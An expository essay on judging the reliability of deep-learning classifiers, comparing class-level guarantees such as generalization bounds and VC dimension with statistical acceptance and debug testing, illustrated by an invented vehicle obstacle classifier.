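# Judging the reliability of deep learning by class of algorithm or by failures found in testing

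## The two ways of judging reliability, and the argument for judging the class

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. Deep learning sets these weights automatically, from examples, in networks with many layers of calculation. Engineers want to use such networks in cars, aircraft and medical devices, but somebody must first decide whether a particular network is reliable enough. With ordinary software, that person can compare the code with a written specification. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that deep learning has a data set in place of traceable requirements, and that the data set describes the problem incompletely at best.

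An assessor can judge a network's reliability in two ways. In a failure-by-failure assessment, the assessor tests the network and judges it by the failures that turn up. In a class-level assessment, the assessor applies what people know about every network of the same kind to the network being assessed. The argument for judging the class is that testing reveals failures only on inputs that somebody tried, whereas a true statement about a whole class of networks also applies to untried inputs. How much this advantage is worth depends on what "class" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

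Suppose a vehicle has a forward-facing camera and a network that labels each image "obstacle" or "clear". A network that sorts inputs into categories is called a classifier, and the categories are its labels. A warning sounds when the label is "obstacle". The developers trained the network on 50,000 hand-labelled images, and it must mislabel at most 1 image in 1,000. The example and its numbers are invented, but this kind of classifier is ordinary.

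### How training turns data into a network

Training begins with an architecture, which sets how many layers the network has, how large each one is, and how they connect, but not the values of the weights. A random number generator, started from a number called the random seed, fills in the first values, and at this stage the network's labels are worthless. A program called the optimiser then runs a small batch of training images through the network, compares the output with the human labels, works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and shifts every weight slightly in that direction. With batches of 100, one pass through the 50,000 images makes 500 such shifts. Developers usually run many passes, then freeze the weights. The trained network that goes into the vehicle is one fixed function from images to labels.

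The training procedure is the recipe that produced the trained network (architecture, data handling, optimiser, random seed). *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) defines it as a map that takes a data set and a random seed and returns a function. Statisticians call this map the algorithm, which can be confusing because in everyday speech the trained network is an algorithm too. If the developers change the seed, or collect another 50,000 images from the same roads, the training procedure stays the same but produces a different trained network. The old and new networks may agree on nearly every image and still fail on different ones.

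### Demands, failures and faults

Most of the remaining terms come from software reliability engineering and are much older than deep learning. A demand is one occasion on which the system must respond, which for the obstacle classifier means one image. A failure is a wrong response to a demand. Some failures matter more than others. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of traffic lights, where reading red as green endangers people but reading green as red only harms performance. The requirement on the obstacle classifier is cruder because it counts missed obstacles and false alarms equally.

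A fault is the defect that causes failures. For example, the obstacle classifier might output "clear" whenever a cyclist appears against a low sun. This one fault would cause a failure on every such image, so its importance depends on how often those images occur. If they make up 1 image in 10,000, the fault accounts for a tenth of the permitted failures, and ten equally common faults would account for all of them. A fault that also required a partial eclipse would cause almost no failures.

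Counting faults is therefore a bad way to measure reliability. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026), a paper about chatbots that takes its concepts from traditional software, cites a classic study of nine large IBM products. About a third of the faults observed there each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

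To weigh faults properly, one needs to know which demands occur and how often. The probability distribution of demands in actual use is the operational profile. Together with the network's behaviour, it fixes the quantity that the requirement is about, the failure probability: the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from its intended use. Written out,

failure probability = Σₓ fail(x) · p(x),

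where the sum runs over all possible images x, fail(x) is 1 if the network labels x wrongly and 0 if it labels x correctly, and p(x) is the chance that x is the next image. Zhao and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers arrived at this same quantity under different names. The former call it generalisation error, and the latter know it as the probability of failure on demand, a measure in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. Without that coincidence, a theorem from learning theory would have no obvious place in a safety argument.

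Because the formula includes p(x), the failure probability depends on more than the trained network. Suppose the obstacle classifier fails on 1 foggy image in 100 and on 1 clear-weather image in 5,000. In a town where 2 per cent of images show fog, it fails on about 0.4 images per thousand and meets the requirement. On a coast where 10 per cent do, the same trained network fails on about 1.2 images per thousand and does not meet the requirement.

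Nobody knows the operational profile exactly, so developers work from samples. Nearly all the mathematics then assumes that the training images and the images encountered in use are independent draws from a single distribution (independent and identically distributed, or "i.i.d."). *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the example of an underwater camera that photographs whatever passes through a strait, and a classifier that has to pick out the seabass. The distribution covers both which pictures the camera takes and how their features relate to the presence of a seabass. Sterkenburg cites one author who finds the i.i.d. assumption quite plausible in some situations and another who is more sceptical.

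Making the assumption even roughly true takes some effort for a camera on a vehicle. At 30 frames a second, one minute of driving yields 1,800 images, but most of them are close copies of their neighbours, so they carry far less information than 1,800 independent draws would. If all the training images came from one summer, winter images are draws from a different distribution.

Even with well-behaved data, the failure rate on the training images tends to understate the network's failure probability, because the optimiser fitted the weights to those images. Developers therefore set aside some labelled images, called the held-out test set, and do not use them to train networks or to choose which trained network to keep. If the held-out images are independent draws from the operational profile, the failure rate on them is a fair estimate of the failure probability.

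### Three things called a class

The obstacle classifier belongs to a class in three senses, and each sense goes with a different kind of sentence.

The hypothesis class is the set of all functions that the architecture could represent under some setting of its weights. In Sterkenburg's seabass example, each picture is described by two numbers, the size of the main object and the brightness, so it can be plotted as a point in a square. If the classifier has to be a straight line across the square, with seabass on one side, the hypothesis class is the set of all such lines. The obstacle classifier's hypothesis class is also a set of functions, but a vast number of weights determine each function, instead of the slope and position of a line.

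Such a set contains many terrible networks, including one that labels every image "clear". A useful statement about the whole hypothesis class therefore has to allow for unreliable members, and takes a form like "For every network of this shape, the failure probability exceeds the failure rate on the training images by at most a given margin." An upper limit of this form, which holds with a stated confidence over the draw of the training images, is a generalization bound. It can cover the terrible networks because they also do badly on the training images. Sterkenburg calls the property behind it "what you see is what you get". Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, an earlier paper with the same main title, stresses that the number of examples such a guarantee needs depends only on the hypothesis class, not on the true distribution. In principle, an assessor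 could therefore calculate the margin before the vehicle is driven.

People also use the word for all the networks that one training procedure could produce. A claim in this sense is that networks trained this way on 50,000 images fail, on average, on so many images per thousand. The average is taken over the data sets that the developers might have collected and the seeds they might have used, while the vehicle carries the network from a single run. Luo and Barber complain that researchers often treat the procedure and a single trained model as interchangeable. For example, researchers will report that logistic regression, a simple, long-established classification method, performs well on some problem after testing one fitted model on held-out data. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) make the same distinction within learning theory, separating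 bounds that hold across a fixed hypothesis class from bounds based on how sensitive a learning algorithm is to a change in its training data.

In the loosest sense, a class is a family of similar systems that were built or trained separately but share a design, a developer, a base model or a purpose. The matching statement about reliability is a record of past failures: "Systems like this one have so far failed so many times in so many images." Regulators already reason this way. Dong and colleagues mention a French rule that a new technical system for railways must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and the US Food and Drug Administration's practice of requiring the maker of a new medical device to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

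A family's record covers different systems, whereas the combined mileage of a thousand vehicles running the same frozen weights is evidence about one trained network. IEC 61508 has an annex on estimating failure probabilities from previous use, but *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) states that it applies only to exactly the same software. Under that condition, the annex does not cover a family's record.

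Because one network belongs to all three classes at once, it is easy to confuse a claim about one class with a claim about another. A supplier who has trained six obstacle classifiers with the same recipe and had no complaints may tell a buyer that "this type of network is reliable". The buyer could take this as a theorem about the architecture, an estimate of the recipe's average reliability, or a report on the six earlier products. The supplier knows only enough to support the last of these.

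### All networks, or all inputs

One can also make a sweeping statement about reliability by keeping a single trained network fixed and generalising over its inputs, rather than over a class of networks. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, do this for a system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. They run a network on every point of a grid of encounter situations, compare its advice with a reference table, and store the points where it is wrong in a small correction table that overrides it. The combined system then gives the right advice at every point of the grid. If the engineers retrained the network, they would have to run the whole comparison again, because the result concerns only that network.

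A generalization bound over a hypothesis class, by contrast, applies to every network in the class, but it limits only each network's probability of error. If the obstacle classifier labels 10,000 images a day and just meets its requirement, the expected number of wrong labels is ten a day, and the bound doesn't identify which ones they will be. The bound covers failures that no test has found in the sense that it limits the total share of demands on which a network fails, counting both found and unfound failures.

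### The argument in five premises

Laid out in full, the case for judging the obstacle classifier by its class needs five premises:

1. Coverage: testing reaches only finitely many of the demands that the network may meet in use.
2. Membership: the deployed network belongs to the class, in the same sense of "class" that the statement about the class uses.
3. Transfer: what holds of the class holds of each of its members.
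4. Strength: the statement is strong enough to matter for the requirement.
5. Constancy: the class and the conditions stay the same once the network is in use.

If all five hold, the statement about the class gives the assessor reason to trust the deployed network on untested demands.

A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 brightness levels for each pixel, can take 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ forms, a number with almost ten thousand digits. Most of these are noise that no camera will ever record, but the ones that look like roads are still far too many to test. Christensen and colleagues give this as the reason statistical testing alone cannot satisfy the guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which also asks for quantifiable generalization bounds.

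Whether a network belongs to a class depends on what "class" means. A network belongs to a hypothesis class if it has the stated architecture. If the class is a training procedure, the network must have come from every step of that procedure, including any selection. For example, if the developers trained ten networks and shipped the one they liked best, a claim about single runs without selection is about a different procedure. If the class is a family, someone has to decide which similarities count, since two obstacle classifiers might share an architecture and a developer but use different cameras.

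The grammar of the three sentences matters most for transfer, which means applying a claim about the class to the single network in the vehicle. A claim about "every network of this shape" already has the form that the premise needs, but an average over training runs or a record of past systems needs a further step before it applies to that network.

Whether a bound is strong enough depends on the failure rate the requirement allows. If a theorem shows that the obstacle classifier fails on at most 30 per cent of images, but the requirement is 0.1 per cent, then even a correct theorem doesn't help the assessor decide whether the classifier meets it. A bound of 100 per cent or more is called vacuous, because it is true of any network and so carries no information.

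Constancy can fail even when the obstacle classifier's weights stay the same. The operator may fit a new camera or send the vehicle to another country, which can leave the classifier operating outside the conditions of the reliability statement. Kaindl and Kramer remark that a Californian highway and an old Italian city would require different distributions, or even different models. According to Zhao, a reliability claim about a classifier can lapse when the model, the preprocessing of its inputs, the labels or the population of users changes.

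One can draw a stronger or a weaker conclusion from these premises. On the strong reading, the statement about the class replaces testing. If a theorem already limits the failures of every network of this shape, there seems to be nothing left for a tester to find out. Kaindl and Kramer defend a more moderate position. They propose a loop in which developers train a classifier, measure its error in controlled experiments, and calculate a generalization bound from the measured error plus a term that depends on the hypothesis class, the training data and the desired confidence. If the bound is too high, the developers start again with more data. If it is low enough, it goes into the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, alongside the failure rates of the hardware. Kaindl and Kramer claim that this procedure, because of its theoretical basis, is more reliable than working with measured errors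 alone. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker similarly describe the practical use of such bounds as formal assurance that the performance developers have observed will persist after deployment. On this reading, the statement about the class still requires a measurement, because it limits only how far the true failure probability can lie above the measured rate.

Zhao and colleagues are moderate in another way. They use evidence about how the developers built, trained and verified a network to support an initial degree of confidence that the failure probability is below some limit. This evidence can include generalization bounds. They then raise or lower that confidence based on records from actual operation. Since the initial evidence rarely fixes a complete probability distribution, they calculate with the most pessimistic one compatible with it.

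## What failures found in testing show about one network

The coverage premise, that testing reaches only finitely many of the demands a network may meet, is clearly true of the obstacle classifier. A test may still provide information about untested images, depending on how the testers chose the images they tried. They may choose images for either of two purposes.

Zhao calls these debug testing and acceptance testing. In debug testing, testers look for failures so that developers can find and fix the underlying faults. They favour hard or suspicious cases, such as cyclists at dusk, rain on the lens, or a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van. In acceptance testing, testers sample images in the proportions expected once the network is in the vehicle, count the failures, and work out what failure probability the count supports. Zhao compares debug testing to a driving lesson, where the instructor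 makes the learner repeat whatever goes badly, and acceptance testing to the driving examination. An acceptance test may well find fewer new faults than a debug test but still provide better evidence about reliability.

### Why a count of failures is not a reliability figure

Suppose debug testers find 400 images that the obstacle classifier mislabels. That count has no denominator, so it doesn't give a failure rate, and a more determined team would have found more failures in the same network. The count may also include one fault many times. If the testers made all 400 images by darkening photographs of cyclists, a single fault could have caused every failure.

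The IBM figures that Zhao cites show that faults in the same product can differ greatly in how often they cause failures. E. N. Adams published the figures in 1984, and Littlewood (2000) reproduces them in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. Adams sorted the faults in nine products into eight groups by the average time a fault would take to cause a failure. In the first product, 34.2 per cent of the faults were in the slowest group, at about 5,000 years, and 0.7 per cent were in the fastest, at 19 months. These rates imply that the slowest group accounts for less than 1 per cent of that product's failures and the fastest for more than 40 per cent.

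This inequality also explains why debugging has diminishing returns. Littlewood gives the record of a command and control system that engineers repaired after each failure. After 40 failures in 6,380 seconds of running, a statistical model put the mean time to the next failure at 289 seconds. After 130 failures in 74,364 seconds, the mean had risen to 1,054 seconds. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so the remaining ones are harder to find and removing them improves reliability less. A long list of faults found late in testing may therefore come from a system that was already reliable, and a short list may be the result of too little testing.

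### What a random sample supports

Acceptance testing does give a reliability figure, and the derivation is short. Let p be the failure probability, and suppose the testers draw m images independently from the operational profile. The network labels each image correctly with probability 1 − p, so it labels all m correctly with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. The larger p is, the less likely such an unbroken run becomes. Setting the probability of the run at 5 per cent and solving for p gives

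(1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m.

After m test images without a failure, the assessor can state with 95 per cent confidence that the network's failure probability is at most about 3/m. A network with a higher failure probability would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

The obstacle classifier may mislabel at most 1 image in 1,000, so it must classify 2,995 test images without a failure. If the assessor decides beforehand to tolerate one failure, the calculation must also include the chance of exactly one failure, which raises the requirement to about 4,740 images. Tolerating two failures raises it to about 6,300.

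The 3/m limit applies to the whole operational profile, including images that nobody tested, and m does not depend on how many different images the camera could record. A sample of 2,995 is enough if the testers drew it at random from the images the camera will record in use. Such a sample puts an upper limit on the network's total share of failures, just as a generalization bound does. The usual argument for judging the class therefore goes too far in assuming that testing cannot cover untested inputs.

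A network that meets the requirement can also easily fail the test. One that fails on 1 image in 2,000, half the rate allowed, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 images without a failure. One that fails on 1 in 10,000 passes about three times in four. Developers who want to be fairly sure of passing therefore need a network that fails far less often than the requirement allows, and a failed test is weak evidence that a network breaches the requirement.

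The calculation also needs test images drawn with the same probabilities as in use. Littlewood and Wright (1997) describe in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* how a simulator can supply test cases chosen this way for the protection system of a nuclear reactor. The engineers pick a type of emergency, such as a burst pipe, at random according to its probability in operation, and then pick details such as the size and position of the break. For the obstacle classifier, the nearest equivalent is to choose frames at random from recordings of many vehicles over a whole year.

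A tester could take a shortcut and use 2,995 consecutive frames, which is 100 seconds of driving at 30 frames a second. If a second of frames carries about as much information as one independent image, the test contains the equivalent of roughly 100 independent images and supports a limit of 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Salako and Zhao (2022) study tests of this kind in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. They note that a sudden change in driving conditions can cause an autonomous vehicle to make a series of mistakes. They also find that in some scenarios a record with no failures should give an assessor less confidence than a record with a few. An unreliable system whose failures come in rare, long clusters also produces long runs of successes, and scattered single failures are evidence that the system is not of this kind.

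Zhao points out that a classifier's reference labels often come from people and can be wrong. If the labellers err on 1 image in 500, a test of 2,995 images will contain about six wrong labels, twice the number of failures expected from a classifier that just meets its requirement. Testers can re-examine every image on which the network and the label disagree, but they will miss those on which both are wrong in the same way.

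### The limit on demonstrating very high reliability

Making the required failure probability ten times lower multiplies the number of test images needed by ten. Littlewood reports that engineers tested the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station on the scale needed for 99 per cent confidence in a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, which is about 46,000 demands without a failure. Testing on that scale is expensive but possible. A failure probability of 1 in a billion, at 95 per cent confidence, requires about 3 billion images without a failure. A camera would have to record continuously for just over three years to produce that many frames, even if every frame counted as an independent draw. A person who spent two seconds labelling each one would need about 190 years without a break.

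Civil aviation has long had a requirement at this level, a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this limit leaves a chance of about one in ten that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years will have at least one such failure.

In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to demonstrate such figures. A system allowed a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait on average more than a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would still wait 114 years.

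Butler and Finelli found that testing would still take far too long if engineers extrapolated from a regular fall in failure probability as they removed faults, rather than testing the final version at length. They used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures and assumed, generously, that it would hold indefinitely. On that assumption, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

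Their conclusion depends on the system receiving many inputs. They calculate that if a system had to respond only once a month, and testers could run each case in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. A classifier that labels every frame from a camera receives far more inputs than that.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit from another direction. They ask what somebody with no prior opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for a time t₀ without a failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that it survives for a further time t is

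t₀ / (t₀ + t),

which comes to one half when t equals t₀. A thousand hours without a failure thus justify only an even bet on the next thousand. To claim an even chance of surviving a million hours after a test of a thousand, the assessor would have to hold almost that belief before the test began.

Knowledge of the network's class is one possible source for such a belief, and the case for judging the class is much stronger for an extreme requirement than for one of 1 in 1,000. A few thousand well-chosen images are enough to show whether the network meets the 1 in 1,000 requirement, without any theory. Because direct testing cannot show whether it meets the extreme one, the assessor must either find other evidence strong enough to fill a gap of several orders of magnitude or not make the claim. Littlewood and Strigini did not think any available evidence about complex software was strong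 enough.

### Fixing a failure and starting again

When a system fails during an acceptance test, developers usually repair the fault and ask to try again, rather than test the same system for longer. Littlewood and Wright considered this situation for the reactor protection system. The operating company had offered to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that the system failed on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, which requires about 4,600 demands without a failure. The regulator would not accept a system with a known fault, whatever the statistics, so any failure would mean a repair. The repaired system would then have to pass the same test, with no credit for its earlier successes. The regulator considered this approach cautious.

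Littlewood and Wright show that restarting the test after a repair can be too lenient, because it discards the failure along with the earlier results. Suppose the obstacle classifier's failure probability is just above 1 in 1,000 and the developers' repairs don't change it. The classifier has a 5 per cent chance of passing each fresh test of 2,995 images, so its chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts is slightly more than half. If the developers can restart indefinitely, the classifier will eventually pass even though its failure probability is still too high.

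Littlewood and Wright's alternative starts by treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates this distribution with all the demands so far, including the failed one. They assume that the repair did not change the failure probability. They defend this pessimism with Adams's data, since the fault just removed may have been one that very rarely causes failures. The amount of further testing required then depends on when the failure occurred.

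They work out two versions. One keeps the original requirement of 99 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. The other requires a probability of about 99 per cent that the next 46 demands all succeed. They chose 46 so that both versions require the same initial test of 4,602 demands. The number of further failure-free demands required after one failure is as follows.

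| Failure occurs on demand | Restarting the count | 99 per cent confidence in the limit | 99 per cent chance for the next 46 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Restarting is too lenient after an early failure and too strict after a late one if the requirement is a confidence limit, and always too lenient if it is a prediction about future demands. Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction for safety-critical systems. Being 99 per cent sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1 per cent chance that it is higher, possibly much higher, and the confidence limit does not reflect how much. For the obstacle classifier, which is allowed to fail about ten times in 10,000 images, the confidence limit seems more natural. At 95 per cent confidence, a failure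 on image 500 would then mean testing about 4,240 further images, instead of the 2,995 required by restarting.

These figures also depend on the assessor's starting distribution. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, repeat the calculation with the most pessimistic starting distribution compatible with a few stated beliefs (conservative Bayesian inference). For small numbers of failures, this calculation typically requires several times as many demands, and up to about ten times as many.

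### Why retraining makes the problem worse

Littlewood and Wright concede that their method does not account for a repair that adds a new fault, which could be of any size. With conventional software, engineers try to contain this risk by changing a few lines and checking what depends on them.

Developers of a neural network usually have no such lines to change. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022) remark in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* that every model has some residual error, so a wrong prediction need not mean that the training program contains a bug. The usual remedy is to collect more images like the one that caused the failure and train again. Retraining shifts weights throughout the network, and the network uses the same weights for every other image.

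Suppose the obstacle classifier fails on 8 images in 10,000. One of the 8 shows a cyclist against a low sun, so the developers add 500 such pictures to the training set and retrain. The new network labels all such cyclists correctly, but it mistakes reflections on wet roads for obstacles on 4 images in 10,000 that the old network labelled correctly. Although the repair fixed the failure the developers targeted, the failure probability has risen from 8 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000, and the network no longer meets the requirement. These numbers are invented, but the training procedure does not rule out such a result.

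Developers can guard against this by running each new network on a stored collection of images that the old one labelled correctly. This check will catch common regressions but will often miss one this rare, since a random sample of 2,000 images has about a 45 per cent chance of containing no wet-road reflection of the troublesome kind. The developers also cannot use the images they have just trained on as test images, so each new attempt at the acceptance test needs a fresh labelled sample.

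The old network's record is hard to use when judging a retrained network. The failure is a reason to doubt the developers' methods, and ignoring it lets them keep trying until they get lucky. But the successes came from a different function, so counting them assumes that retraining did no harm. Three years after the paper with Wright, Littlewood recommended treating a repaired program as new and counting only its performance since the last repair, because the repair might be a bad one. An assessor of networks can address both concerns by requiring the longer of the two tests. After a failure on image 500, that is about 4,240 fresh images. After any failure later than about image 1,745, it is the full 2,995, because the rule that keeps the whole record would require fewer.

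A weakness of judging a network by its own failures is that the results describe only that network. A developer who retrains every month must therefore find thousands of new labelled images every month to test each new network. A sound statement about the training procedure or the hypothesis class would at least still apply to the next network.

### When the conditions of use change

A test result can also stop being valid when the network hasn't changed, as the comparison of the town with the foggy coast showed. Suppose the obstacle classifier fails on 1 image in 10,000 by day and 1 in 100 by night. If 1 per cent of the images come from night driving, the failure probability is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.02 per cent, a fifth of what the requirement allows. If the operator moves the vehicle to a delivery service that does half its driving at night, the failure probability rises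 to about 0.5 per cent, five times the limit.

The original acceptance test gives little warning of this. A sample of 2,995 images drawn for the old use contains about 30 night images, and the classifier has a 55 per cent chance of labelling the whole sample correctly. Thirty night images without a failure support an upper limit no lower than about 10 per cent on the failure rate at night. For use that is half at night, the same test therefore supports an overall upper limit of about 5 per cent, fifty times the requirement, although its limit of 0.1 per cent was correct for the old use.

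Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Assessors who know a network's failure rates by day and by night can easily calculate its reliability for a given mix of the two. But they must know beforehand that darkness is the condition that matters, and they need enough images from each condition, which are harder to get as they divide the input space into smaller cells.

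Even changes in the data that nobody notices may matter. In *Operational Accuracy Assessment of CNN-based Image Classifiers*, Guerriero (2022) cites experiments in which a broad range of trained models lost up to 15 per cent in accuracy when researchers gave them completely new data. He lists several possible causes, including unrepresentative data sets and the use of test images during training. However, changed use is no particular reason to judge a network by its class of algorithm. When the distribution changes, a generalization bound that assumes independent draws from one distribution no longer holds, and neither does the test result.

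### How failure-seeking tests can yield an estimate

Debug testers would go straight to the night images, where the failures are. Zhao notes that their results can still count towards a reliability estimate if they use importance sampling, which means testing some cases more often than they occur in use and correcting for it afterwards. Let p(x) be the chance that image x comes next in operation, as before, and q(x) the chance that the testers pick it. If they test n images, the estimate is

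failure probability ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ fail(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

If testers pick an image ten times as often as it occurs in use, a failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimated failure rate is right on average as long as the testers have some chance of picking each image that could cause a failure in use.

Take the vehicle that drives at night 1 per cent of the time, and let the testers toss a coin for each of 2,000 images to decide between day and night. Each night failure then carries a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each day failure a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. On average they will see 10 night failures and 0.1 day failures, which gives

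(10 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.98) / 2,000 ≈ 0.0002,

the correct answer. An ordinary random sample of 2,000 images would have produced 0.4 failures on average, and its estimate would have been about equally precise. For the same labelling effort, the developers get 25 times as many failures to learn from. When the vehicle moves to half-night use both weights become 1, and the same test results give the new failure probability of 0.5 per cent without a single new image.

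Guerriero develops such a method, called DeepEST, for image classifiers. It selects a small number of images for people to label from a large unlabelled set collected in operation. It uses auxiliary information, such as the network's confidence in its output, to favour likely mistakes. The aim is to expose as many misclassifications as possible and still obtain an unbiased estimate of accuracy in operation.

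The method reduces the number of images needed for a very strict requirement only if the testers can guess where the failures are. If they almost never pick a kind of image that is common in use, a single failure on that kind will get such a large weight that it outweighs all the others. The method also needs both probabilities for each tested image, or at least their ratio. When a tester has altered a picture pixel by pixel until the network mislabels it, nobody knows how often the camera would record that picture. Testers therefore can't give the failure a weight in the sum, though it may still help the developers improve the network.

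## Guarantees that hold for every network in a hypothesis class

The obstacle classifier keeps the same architecture when it is retrained, so it stays in its hypothesis class and a guarantee for the whole class would still apply. Learning theorists call the strongest guarantee of this kind uniform convergence. It means that, for nearly every set of training images the developers might have drawn, every network in the class has a failure rate on those images close to its true failure probability.

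### How one bound can cover a whole class

These guarantees start from the calculation behind the 3/m rule for acceptance tests. If a single network, fixed before anyone collected the images, has a failure probability greater than ε, the probability that it labels all n independent images correctly is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).

The calculation doesn't work for a trained network judged on its own training images, because the optimiser chose the network for doing well on them. One person who guesses the answers to twenty true-or-false questions has about a one in a million chance of a perfect score. If a million people guess, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 60 per cent, and picking out that person afterwards doesn't show that they knew any of the answers. The optimiser similarly picks one network from all those the architecture can represent, which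 number far more than a million.

The way round this is to add up the chances of being misled. Suppose the class contains N networks, and call a network misleading if its failure probability is greater than ε but it labels all n training images correctly. Each network has a chance of less than e^(−εn) of being misleading, so the chance that the class contains any misleading network is less than N times that. Setting this total equal to δ, the risk of error that the assessor accepts, gives

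N · e^(−εn) = δ, so ε = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With confidence 1 − δ, every network in the class that makes no training errors has a failure probability of at most (ln N + ln(1/δ))/n, where N is the number of networks in the class and n is the number of training examples.

This guarantee applies to the network in the vehicle however the developers chose it, and it requires no held-out test set. They may have trained ten networks and shipped the one they liked best, or adjusted the optimiser for months while watching the training results. The bound still holds because the sum already includes every network they could have chosen. However, the confidence refers to the draw of the training images. At 95 per cent confidence, up to one draw in twenty may leave a misleading network in the class, and an optimiser that drives training errors to zero may well select it.

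If the class has only one member, ln N is zero and the formula gives 3/n, the same as the acceptance-test result. For larger classes, the formula adds ln N divided by n because the same images are used both to choose the network and to evaluate it.

### The bound for the obstacle classifier

Suppose the obstacle classifier has one million weights, each stored in 32 bits. The number of possible settings, N, is then 2 to the power of 32 million, and ln N is about 22.2 million. Dividing by the 50,000 training images gives a bound of about 444, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reaching the required 1 in 1,000 would take about 22 billion training images, which one person labeling nonstop at two seconds per image would need about 1,400 years to label.

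If the developers instead held out 50,000 images and the network labelled all of them correctly, the upper limit on its error rate at the same confidence would be about 6 in 100,000. This limit is roughly seven million times lower for the same amount of labelling, because the developers fixed the network before testing it on the images.

The class bound improves a great deal if the assessor divides the permitted risk δ unequally among the networks, which the derivation allows. Network h can get any share P(h), as long as the shares add up to no more than 1, and ln(1/P(h)) then replaces ln N in the bound. The assessor can conveniently set the shares by choosing a code that describes each network by a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. A network whose description takes C bits gets a share of 2 to the power of −C, so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.693 × C.

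If the code describes the trained obstacle classifier in 1,000 bits, the bound is (693 + 3)/50,000, or about 1.4 per cent. The bound is no longer vacuous, even though the architecture still has a million weights. But the developers must choose the code before they see the training images. Otherwise they could describe the finished network with the single bit "1" and claim a bound of less than 1 in 10,000 for any network that fits the data.

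Even 1.4 per cent is fourteen times the permitted failure rate. To meet the requirement with 50,000 images, the network's description would have to fit into 67 bits, about eight characters of plain text, which seems too little to record the difference between a cyclist and a lamp post.

### Counting labellings instead of networks

Counting every setting of the weights overstates the size of the class. Swapping two units within a layer, along with all their connections, reorders the weights but doesn't change the function the network computes. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a way to count only the differences that show up on a finite set of inputs. The VC dimension, named after them, is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way.

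The VC dimension of straight lines in a plane is three, because lines can divide three points that aren't in a row in all eight possible ways but can't divide any four points in all sixteen. Once the number of inputs exceeds the VC dimension, the number of labellings the class can produce grows much more slowly than the total number of labellings, so even an infinite class can have a finite bound. For the underwater camera that picks out seabass with a straight line, a standard version of the bound limits the error rate to about 0.2 per cent if the line makes no errors on 50,000 pictures.

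If the VC dimension is at least as large as the number of training images, the theory gives no useful guarantee. The class may then contain a matching network for every possible labeling of those images, in which case a perfect training score is no evidence that the network has found a real pattern.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether ordinary networks are this flexible. They took CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained several standard networks on it without changing the optimiser's settings. A version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million weights matched the random labels on 100 per cent of the training images. It classified 9.78 per cent of the test images correctly, no better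 than guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100 per cent in training, and it classified 85.75 per cent of the test images correctly.

The networks also fitted images of random noise. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95.2 per cent of the random labels. Training on random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor.

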